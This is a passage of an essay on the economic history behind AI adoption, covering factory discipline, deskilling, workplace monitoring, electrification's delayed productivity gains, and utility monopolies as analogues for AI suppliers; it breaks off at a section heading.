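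Reviewing *The Eye of the Master*, Kohlbry (2024) objects that the book does not explain concretely how relations between workers and employers drove the technology's development. Answering a similar criticism, Pasquinelli says that ethnography was never the book's purpose or method. Pasquinelli (2026) has since tried to combine his account with others, including theories that emphasise conflict at work.

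His argument is strong for mathematical tables, where Babbage said openly that he wanted to mechanise the work of de Prony's computers. It is weaker for neural networks. Rosenblatt took some of his ideas from psychological testing, but an employer's wish to control workers need not have had anything to do with it. Unlike the Difference Engine, a modern AI model can learn a task from finished examples, so an employer may no longer need to divide the task into steps before automating it.

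### Why employers built factories

Historians disagree about whether employers gathered workers into factories to produce more cheaply or to control them. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that the purpose was control. Before factories, merchants delivered yarn to weavers at home and collected the cloth. The weavers chose their own hours and could keep some of the yarn. Factories ended both practices, so the owner got more work and more of the output even with the same tools.

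Marglin was also sceptical of Smith's account of pin-making, in which specialised workers save the time others lose switching between tasks. One person could save nearly as much time by straightening wire for several days and then sharpening it for several more. Marglin concluded that employers kept each worker to a single step so that no worker could make and sell the product without the employer.

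Babbage's principle partly answers this. A worker who rotates between tasks saves time on switching but still expects skilled pay for simple work, so the employer has a reason to divide the work even if he does not care about control. But the principle does not rule out Marglin's motive, since a division that lowers the wage bill also makes each worker easier to replace.

David Landes, in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986), defended the older view that factories replaced home production because they were more efficient. Merchants could have gathered workers into large workshops long before the Industrial Revolution, and some did, but most production stayed in people's homes until powered machinery made factory production much cheaper. If discipline had been enough to make factories profitable, they should have spread earlier.

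Gregory Clark offered a third explanation in *Factory Discipline* (1994). He agreed that the rules made people work harder than they would have chosen to, but thought workers accepted this because they earned more. In effect, they hired employers to supply the self-control they lacked. An experiment in an Indian data-entry office gives this idea some support. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered workers a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and gave them nothing extra if they met it, and the workers chose it 36% of the time.

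Nineteenth-century mill workers had far less choice than the Indian workers, who could choose a new target each day. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, contemporaries reported that factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had left another employer. Many of the first factory workers were children, who had not chosen factory discipline. Some handloom weavers accepted lower pay to avoid it.

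Landes better explains why factories spread when they did, while Marglin and Thompson better explain what owners could do once they had them. The two accounts are compatible, because a mill owner who bought power looms only to save money still ended up deciding when his weavers started work. An employer who adopts AI to save money could likewise gain control over staff without seeking it.

### Deskilling and its critics

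Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is probably the most influential modern account of how machines take skill from workers, as Pasquinelli (2024) notes. Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They find out how skilled people do a job, turn that knowledge into instructions, and hire cheaper workers to follow them. He based this account on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements with a stopwatch. Braverman thought the same was happening in offices, and he revived interest in Babbage's plans to mechanise mental work.

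Critics replied that machines often create a need for new skills. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, the economist James Bessen used records of individual weavers in American power-loom mills. He found that the looms removed some tasks, but the rest took weavers a long time to master, and skill at them became more valuable. Goldin and Katz (1998) found that American manufacturers in the early twentieth century employed better-educated workers where they used more advanced production methods. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), added that employers often give skilled staff "responsible autonomy", because close supervision is expensive and provokes resistance.

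These objections seriously weaken Braverman's claim that work in general loses skill, but they do less damage to his account of how an employer can take control of a particular craft. Bessen's weavers became skilled at running power looms, but the mill owned the looms, so they could not use their skill to work for themselves the way handloom weavers had.

The historian David Noble gave the most detailed example of such a choice in *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools in the United States. After the Second World War, engineers could automate metal-cutting in two ways. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the movements on tape, which the machine then replayed to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing and put it on tape, so the machinist only had to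 set up the machine and watch it run.

Industry largely chose numerical control. Noble thought managers preferred it partly because it took programming away from machinists. *Ben Tarnoff on AI* lists other motives from Noble's account, including a fascination with automation and a fear of falling behind competitors, but says Noble especially emphasised labour discipline.

There were also good technical reasons for the choice. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work on numerical control because it needed aircraft parts with complicated curves. Recording a machinist's movements would not work for a part that the machinist could not cut by hand. Numerical control did not always have the effect that managers wanted, since machinists still had to correct mistakes in the programs. The technology also allowed either machinists or a separate office to write the programs. Many German firms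 later had machinists write them at the machine, while British firms more often used a separate office.

A more famous example is much harder to rely on. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed moulding machines in the 1880s to break a union of skilled iron moulders, even though the machines did not make castings more cheaply. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (Newton and Dhole, 2023) applies the story to AI. But Winner took it from Robert Ozanne's history of the company's labour relations, so its many retellings add no independent evidence. Bernward Joerges (1999) has disputed Winner's other well-known example, the low bridges said to have kept buses off Long Island's parkways. Noble's history better supports the claim that employers sometimes choose machines for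 the control they give.

### Learning from experts' work

Record-playback is the closest precedent for training an AI model on records of experts at work. A tape could reproduce only the part that the machinist had already made, so the employer still needed a machinist for every new design, which left machinists with some bargaining power. An AI model, however, can apply what it learns from thousands of recorded cases to new ones, so recording could take away much of the bargaining power of today's experts.

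In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as their company introduced a system that suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to what the best agents did. Agents with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those with two months' experience did as well as agents with over six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

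Beginners became more independent as well as faster, since customers asked to speak to a manager less often. They also seem to have learned from the suggestions, because they still did better than before when the system was down. For them, this was the opposite of deskilling. But the best agents had supplied knowledge that made their less experienced colleagues better substitutes for them. The employer could have used this to hold down the best agents' pay or direct them more closely, though the results do not show that it did.

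People learn less when AI does the part of the work they needed to practise. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. A random half could use an AI assistant. This group averaged 50% on a later test without AI, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment was small and covered one short session, so it is weak evidence of what happens over a career.

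Experienced workers may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the doctors' workload or patients could also explain the fall. If AI did weaken the doctors' skills, hospitals and doctors that rely on it would find it harder to do without.

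These findings are consistent if the effect on skill depends on whether the worker or the AI does the thinking. The call-centre agents saw an example of a good reply and still had to decide whether to use it. The programmers could get working code without understanding it, and the doctors could wait for the software to mark a suspicious spot. An employer who wants staff to keep their skills can therefore design the work so that staff still do the thinking, but may see little reason to pay for this if the AI is always available.

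### Monitoring and algorithmic management

AI can also give employers more command over workers without learning to do their jobs. Factory owners needed overseers to watch their workers, whereas software can record every call, keystroke or delivery very cheaply. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that this could bring minute-by-minute control to all kinds of work. They accept that some monitoring protects workers, for example from harassment, but cite evidence that employers use technology to make people work harder and encourage them to take shortcuts on safety.

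Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, tracking progress or rating performance. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 managers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include fairly simple software, so they do not measure the use of advanced AI.

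Most of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, but about 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a mistake, and 27% could not easily follow the tools' logic. A supervisor who passes on a software-generated rating that she cannot explain has authority over the worker but little control over the decision. In this way, software can reduce the discretion of junior managers as well as that of the people they supervise.

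Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined results from 94 samples of workers under electronic monitoring and found no improvement in performance on average, and slightly more stress. This counts against a simple version of Clark's argument, in which supervision raises output and workers share in the proceeds. But the average covers many kinds of work, and an employer may value monitoring for other reasons, such as gathering evidence to dismiss someone.

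Workers do better when they can decide how to use AI. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues gave a random selection of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI tool for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. Their mix of tasks did not noticeably change. Over a longer period, though, an employer who learned of the two spare hours could fill them with more work.

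### When AI favours the worker

Babbage's arithmetic helps to show when AI would strengthen employers and when it would have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the product cost £36 when an employer divided the work into a skilled part and a simple part. Suppose AI can now do one of these parts for £4:

| What AI does | What people do | Total cost | Who gains command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skilled part | 8 simple hours at £2 | £20 | The employer, who no longer needs a craftsman |
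| The simple part | 2 skilled hours at £10 | £24 | The craftsman, who can make the whole product alone |

If AI does the skilled part of the work, the employer can hire anyone willing to work for £2 an hour. This is the pattern Braverman described. If AI does the simple part, a craftsman can make the product for less than the divided workforce could, and no longer needs an employer to organise other people. If AI does both parts, there is nobody left to command, and control depends on who owns or directs the AI.

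Image generators could make commercial illustrators more independent or replace them. Newton and Dhole point out that studios divided up the work on a picture long before computers, with one person sketching the outline, another inking the figures and another adding the colour. An illustrator with an image generator could do all of these steps alone and sell finished work directly to clients. But a publisher could use the same generator instead of hiring an illustrator. The outcome depends on whether clients will pay for the illustrator's judgement once anyone can produce a passable picture.

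Cotton spinning offers a similar contrast. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an early historian of the industry who said that the spinning jenny "simply multiplied human hands", while the water-frame, a larger machine used in factories, replaced skill. A spinner could also keep a small jenny at home. An AI assistant that a lawyer rents herself and can take to her next job resembles the jenny in both respects. An assistant that her firm trains on her files and keeps when she leaves is closer to the water-frame.

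Even a worker who benefits from AI may not benefit for long. The craftsman in the table keeps his advantage only while AI cannot do the skilled part of the work, and each job he completes with its help may produce records that AI can learn from. His position is more secure if he can decide who keeps those records, or if customers want a named person to take responsibility for the result.

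## Electrification and the slow reorganisation of firms

American factories needed about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but factory output per hour of work grew slowly until after the First World War, when many owners rebuilt their factories around electric motors. People who compare AI with electricity expect a similar delay, because a firm that rents an AI system still has to change how its staff work. If they are right, societies will have years to decide how firms use AI and who supervises it. Societies could have less time if AI needs little reorganisation, or can do much of the reorganising itself.

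The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard precedent for slow gains from computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow had said that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos.

Dynamos were not really everywhere in 1900, though. David himself notes that in 1899 electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives the figures for the following decades:

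| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | Just under 25% |
| 1919 | Over 53% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

Electricity had, unsurprisingly, done little for productivity by 1900, when so few motors were in use. The slow growth up to 1919 is harder to explain, because by then motors supplied more than half of the power. Output per hour had been growing by only 1.3% a year, compared with 3.1% a year after 1919.

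### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even when workers were using only a few machines, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

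The first factory owners to buy large electric motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s, some owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady ran 43 motors this way. One department could work at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and the system typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so a 25% saving lowered total costs by 0.75% at most, and few owners would rebuild a factory for that.

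The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. Owners could then take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials did not have to travel back and forth. With the ceiling clear, they could install cranes and better lighting. Operators could control the speed of their machines more precisely, and a firm could add a new department without rehanging shafts.

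In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These estimates came from early adopters, who probably had more to gain than most. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

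### Why the gains took so long

Engineers knew all this by 1901, but unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, partly because cheap power came late. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities, which had larger and more efficient generators. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers adapted 30% of their products for individual motors.

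David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing water- and steam-powered plants that still worked. A firm building a new factory had no old plant to scrap and could design the building around unit drive from the start.

Productivity rose sharply when the change came. By Devine's figures, American manufacturers increased their output by 64% between 1919 and 1929, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a common cause.

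They do not think electricity was the only cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. The 1920s were also a good time to raise money for new plant. So even a technology that was ready for use produced its full gains only when other conditions gave owners a reason to rebuild their factories, and nobody could have predicted when that would happen from the technology alone.

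Reorganisation also affected who decided how the work was done. David and Wright argue that unit drive gave workers more discretion, because each machine no longer depended on a shared shaft. But unit drive also let factories arrange machines more freely, which suited Henry Ford's assembly line, where managers could speed up the work. Electric motors made both greater worker discretion and the assembly line possible, and factory owners chose between them.

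### The productivity J-curve

Spending on reorganisation can make a new technology look less productive than it is. The technology yields little without redesign, skills and equipment, and economists call spending on these complementary investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that much of this investment goes into things that national accounts measure poorly, such as better procedures. The statistics count the hours spent creating these procedures but not the procedures themselves. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises quickly later, forming a J on a graph.

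Suppose each of a firm's 100 employees produces goods worth £100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 12%.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | £10m | £9m | £11.2m |
| New procedures created per year, valued at cost | None | £1m | None |
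| Measured output per employee | £100,000 | £90,000 | £112,000 |
| Output per employee, including procedures | £100,000 | £100,000 | £112,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the staff are producing as much as before in a different form. In the third year it jumps by 24%, about twice the true increase.

Even 12% is too high, because the firm now relies on procedures worth £2m that the statistics do not include as an input. If it had rented them from a consultant for £600,000 a year, it would deduct the rent from the extra £1.2m, leaving a gain of 6%. Official figures can therefore understate the benefits of a technology while firms are investing in it and overstate them afterwards.

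Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, once unmeasured investment related to computers and software is included. According to the 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, the effect of AI was still small but growing. Both versions of the paper appeared before ChatGPT, so neither shows how large the effect is today.

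The J-curve can be used to excuse disappointing results, because bad investments also start with a dip. If the ten employees in the example spend two years on procedures that nobody ever uses, the firm reports the same 10% fall, but the loss is real. The official figures for the two cases are identical until the third year.

### How long past technologies took

Steam was slower than electricity to raise growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam had its greatest effect on British growth about a hundred years after James Watt's invention, and that it realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. Computing seems to have been faster than either. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860 with electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929 and information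 technology there from 1974 to 2000. He concluded that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995, and suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from it sooner.

*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) also finds a long delay in all three cases. These cases are weak evidence that the delays are getting shorter and that AI's will be shorter still, because there are only three of them and the length of each delay depends on when one starts counting. Computing took about twenty years counting from the first microprocessors, but more than twice as long counting from the first electronic computers.

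The delays also had different causes. Steam needed a better engine, and Devine notes that factories changing from water to steam did not have to alter their layout much. Electricity needed cheap power, new machine tools and the replacement of old buildings. AI models have improved far more quickly than steam engines did, and most offices already have the computers and connections to use them. Only the time people take to reorganise their work remains comparable, so a forecast for AI should start from that time rather than from an average of past delays.

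### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case that AI will follow this pattern. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. They think AI may transform the economy as electricity did, but that this will take decades and that AI will be a tool people can keep under control. David's history of the dynamo is one of their main examples.

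They argue that AI's effects depend on several stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with a built-in assistant. Then people have to start using the products, and organisations have to change in response. Narayanan, in slides on the same argument, calls the last two stages early adoption and adaptation. Invention can be very fast without making adaptation any faster.

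The need for safety slows the development of useful products. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting patients doctors had already diagnosed. Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can hurt people. The AI system AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder trials on real roads.

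Early adoption figures can overstate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it spread faster than the personal computer once one allows for how much people used each, and for the computer's higher cost.

### Who keeps control on this view

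Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people can decide how much power a system gets, because it can make payments or alter a patient's treatment only if someone connects it to the bank account or the hospital. They therefore see losing control to AI mainly as a risk that comes from how AI is deployed.

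They propose that firms limit each system's access to what it needs, audit it regularly, make its actions reversible and install automatic shut-offs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because someone with thousands to approve will stop reading them, and a firm that insists on careful approval may lose business to a less careful rival.

On this account, a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Industrial work has already changed this way. Most people once worked with their hands, whereas factory workers today often monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns.

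Weaving was an earlier and harsher case of the same change. Mill owners needed people to mind the power looms, but gave many of these jobs to women and children for low pay. New supervisory jobs may therefore do little for the people whose old jobs disappear. Someone can also supervise a machine without being in charge of it. A loom minder could stop the loom when a thread broke, but the mill owner decided what it wove and how fast it ran.

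If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the managers of firms that adopt AI will mostly control how people work with it, within limits that governments set. Who owns the models would matter less, if firms can switch between suppliers. This conclusion also assumes, at a minimum, that people working with AI can still judge what it does and that firms lose money when they control their systems badly.

"AI as Normal Technology" defends the second assumption with the history of self-driving cars. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, and lost its licence and then its business. But the paper also lists industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which firms neglected safety until regulators made them pay for doing so. The market therefore protects human control best where a mistake quickly harms the firm that made it, and less where the harm falls on outsiders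 or takes years to appear. The argument also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an opponent may be greatest.

### Objections to the comparison with electricity

Unlike electricity, software spreads without new wiring. A firm can start using an AI model within a day, over the internet connection it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people with access to AI still need time to change their habits and learn which mistakes to look out for. This is a good reason not to expect the economy to change within months, but it does not justify expecting a delay of forty years. Much of the delay with electricity came from the need for new power stations, machine tools and buildings, whereas an office can change its procedures without rebuilding.

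Existing firms have something like an old factory in their outdated software, scattered records and the jobs designed around both. New firms do not, so if the comparison with electricity holds, they should reorganise around AI first, and established firms may lose ground to them before adapting.

A more serious objection is that AI may do its own complementary work. An AI system can write software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and teach staff to use them, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system would have to learn it through experience in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. They argue that privacy rules and the consequences of errors would slow this learning. They also expect AI to speed up AI research gradually, since researchers already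 rely on it heavily.

Their answer is convincing for a hospital but less so for a software company, where an AI system can run a program, see that it fails and try again at almost no cost. The objection probably holds for some industries long before it holds for others.

Other critics object that a mind is too unlike a motor for the comparison to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will be gradual to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, since a technology unlike any of its predecessors could also have gradual effects at first. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most or all of their big decisions, and objects that hardly anyone would call such a system normal.

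Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe the relationship between a technology and society. It treats the comparison of AI with human intelligence as a distraction, since people have always used tools to go beyond their natural abilities. But a chief executive who relies on an AI system is a difficult case for this view. She keeps command of the firm because she could overrule the system at any time. If she never has grounds to disagree with it, though, she is no longer really directing the firm. The evidence that technologies spread slowly cannot settle whether this will happen, because firms could also hand over their decisions slowly.

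### How far AI has changed work so far

Generative AI played about as small a part in American work in 2024 as electric motors did in 1899. Motors then made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours in 2024 and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Counts of firms using AI are harder to compare with the figures for electricity. The Census Bureau's mid-2025 figure, roughly 9% of American firms, includes any firm that had recently used AI in its production, however little. A steam-powered mill with one electric motor would have counted as an adopter in such a survey, but would have added almost nothing to the electricity figures in Devine's table.

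One would expect small gains at this stage if firms were at the bottom of a J-curve, but also if AI were less useful than its buyers hoped. Knowing whether firms are reorganising would help distinguish these explanations.

In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, office workers with an AI tool spent less time on email, but their mix of tasks did not noticeably change. This resembles the mill at Taftville, where new motors turned the old shafts. But the experiment lasted only six months, and the tool went to individuals, who could hardly rearrange their firms' work on their own.

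Software should be the industry where reorganisation causes the least delay, because AI systems write code well and firms can distribute programs instantly. Yet even there, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and appeared modest. AI has since taken over much more of the coding, at least at Anthropic, whose models wrote most of its new code by May 2026. But that share doesn't measure how much sooner the company finished its products.

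Writing code faster does little to speed up a product's development if people still have to check all the code. If a team's programmers write eight changes to a program each week and its reviewers can check ten, the team can release eight. If AI lets the programmers write 22, the team can release only ten, an increase of 25%. A better coding assistant would not help until the reviewers could check more.

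The firm could train more reviewers, or redesign its software so that a faulty change does little damage and needs less checking. Like rearranging a factory, these are complementary investments that take time. Letting AI review the changes as well would be quicker, and the pressure to do so will grow as unchecked code accumulates.

Electricity is a poor guide here. A factory owner who took down the line shafts removed an obstacle to production and gained more control over the layout of his factory. Reviewing the work of AI systems also slows production, but it is one of the main ways a firm's staff know what those systems have done. A firm that stopped reviewing could get its productivity gains much sooner than the history of the dynamo suggests, but it would have less control over what it produced.

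## Suppliers, users and states: who gained from steam and electricity

An American factory owner who put a motor on every machine in the 1920s usually bought the electricity from a utility. The utility owned the generators and could disconnect him, but he decided how to run the factory. An insurer that rents an AI model is in a similar position. The number of suppliers and what the law lets them do affect how much such a customer depends on its supplier.

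### How little innovators keep

James Watt made more from his invention than most inventors do. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mine owners a third of the money their steam engine saved on coal compared with the older type. Parliament had extended Watt's patent to 1800, and he sued people who infringed it. Even so, the owners kept the other two-thirds of the savings, and all of them once the patent expired. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how Cornish engineers published regular figures on each engine's performance from 1811, so that anyone could copy the best designs, and how efficiency roughly tripled by the 1840s. Steam's largest effects on British growth came later still.

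In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital.

Nordhaus reasoned that an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and that competition determines who gets the saving. If the innovator can keep it, prices do not fall and profits rise. If competitors soon copy the innovation, prices fall along with costs. He therefore used data on productivity, prices and profits, rather than following individual inventions, to estimate that innovators at first kept about 7% of a new saving. He judged that competition then reduced this share by about 20% a year.

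On these figures, if an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. After ten years the innovator has kept about $31 of the $1,000 saved, and will get almost nothing from later savings. Firms that adopt the innovation also lose much of their gain to customers once their rivals adopt it too, as Ricardo expected.

The 2.2% figure is an average over many small improvements in competitive industries, and it depends partly on Nordhaus's judgement about how fast profits erode. A small share of a very large gain can also make someone extremely rich. Above all, he measured income rather than control, and a supplier with modest profits might still decide who can use its technology and on what terms. Electric utilities had this power because customers in most places had only one supplier.

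### How electricity supply became a monopoly

A power station is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. Suppose one costs $1,000 a day to own, plus 1 cent of fuel for each unit of electricity. Each unit then costs 6 cents if the station sells 20,000 a day, but only 2 cents if it sells 100,000. A large company can therefore undercut a small one, and two companies serving the same street also have to pay for two sets of wires.

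Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built his business on this arithmetic after taking over a Chicago electricity company in 1892. He also saw that customers who used power at different times could share a generator. If a factory needs 1,000 kilowatts during the day and nearby homes need 1,000 in the evening, two suppliers must build 2,000 kilowatts of capacity between them, but one supplier serving both needs only 1,000. Insull offered low prices to large daytime users, many of whom had their own generators, and bought local rivals. By 1907 his company dominated Chicago.

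Insull wanted regulation, and in 1898 he proposed that states give each utility an exclusive territory and set its prices. He argued that competition made electricity more expensive, because investors charged more to lend to a company that might lose its customers. State commissions also suited him better than bargaining with city politicians or having cities take over the business. New York and Wisconsin created commissions with power over electric utilities in 1907, and most other states followed.

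The commissions could not easily control the holding companies that came next. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and Insull and others stacked several of them on top of the utilities. Suppose a utility worth $100 million has raised half its money from bonds and half from voting shares. Just over half of those shares would cost about $25 million and give the buyer control of the utility. If the buyer is a holding company financed in the same way, about $6.25 million is enough to control it, and through it the utility. Adding a second holding company above the first reduces the cost of control to about $1.6 million.

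This arrangement let a few people control utilities in many states with little money of their own. By 1932, according to the US Energy Information Administration, eight holding companies controlled 73% of the investor-owned electricity business. Small utilities gained access to better engineers and cheaper finance. But holding companies also sold services to their own utilities at inflated prices, which the utilities passed on to customers. State commissions could examine a utility's books but often had no authority over its holding company.

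Insull's companies collapsed in 1932, ruining many small investors. Three years later Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which generally limited each holding company to a single connected system and gave a federal agency power to enforce this. The act remained law until 2005.

Governments also supplied electricity themselves. Only about one American farm in ten had it in the mid-1930s, because private utilities expected to lose money on lines to scattered farms. The federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build the lines, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power. Britain went further, building a national grid under a public board from 1926 and nationalising the whole industry in 1948.

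Stigler and Friedland (1962), in *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, compared American states with and without regulatory commissions and found little sign that the early commissions had lowered electricity prices. Public lending to farmers was a clearer success because it brought electricity to people whom private suppliers had left out.

### Chips, data centres and models

AI developers also pay most of their costs before the first sale. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $1 billion in under three years, which few companies can afford. Large data centres also have Insull's advantage of sharing equipment between customers. The same chips can serve office workers by day and train a new model at night.

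Nvidia, the main chip supplier, earns far more than the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. It sold $89 billion worth of data-centre equipment in the three months to 26 July 2026, equivalent to $356 billion a year (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, August 2026). Axios put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), and Reuters put Anthropic's at over $65 billion a year by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Both developers' figures rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, Nvidia's data-centre business brought in more than twice as much as the two developers combined.

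Owners of data centres are spending heavily in the hope of similar returns. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Those returns may not come. British investors put enormous sums into railways in the 1840s. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but passengers and manufacturers could still use the railways that were built.

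Falling prices limit how much of the gains from AI developers can keep. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Developers' revenue has still grown, because customers use far more AI and many pay extra for the newest models.

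Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. On that estimate, a developer can charge a high price for a new ability for only a few months before customers have a cheap substitute. This is much faster than the erosion Nordhaus assumed. A developer can stay ahead by releasing a better model every few months, but it has to keep paying for training.

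Open weights do less to weaken the owners of chips and data centres, because anyone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it. Suppliers at different levels are also buying into each other's businesses. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which buys computing power from them. Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, and The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to keep the site open (*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, September 2026). Such ties may make AI cheaper or easier to use, but, as with the utilities' holding companies, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a supplier is charging a fair price or favouring its own partners.

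The market for AI models is still much less of a monopoly than electricity supply was. A customer can reach several developers over one internet connection, whereas a house in Chicago had one set of wires. Chip supply is more concentrated, because new factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. A firm that adopts AI can therefore bargain with developers more easily than developers can bargain with chip suppliers. That could change if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, or if a firm relied so heavily on one model that switching became expensive.

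### Regulating AI as a utility

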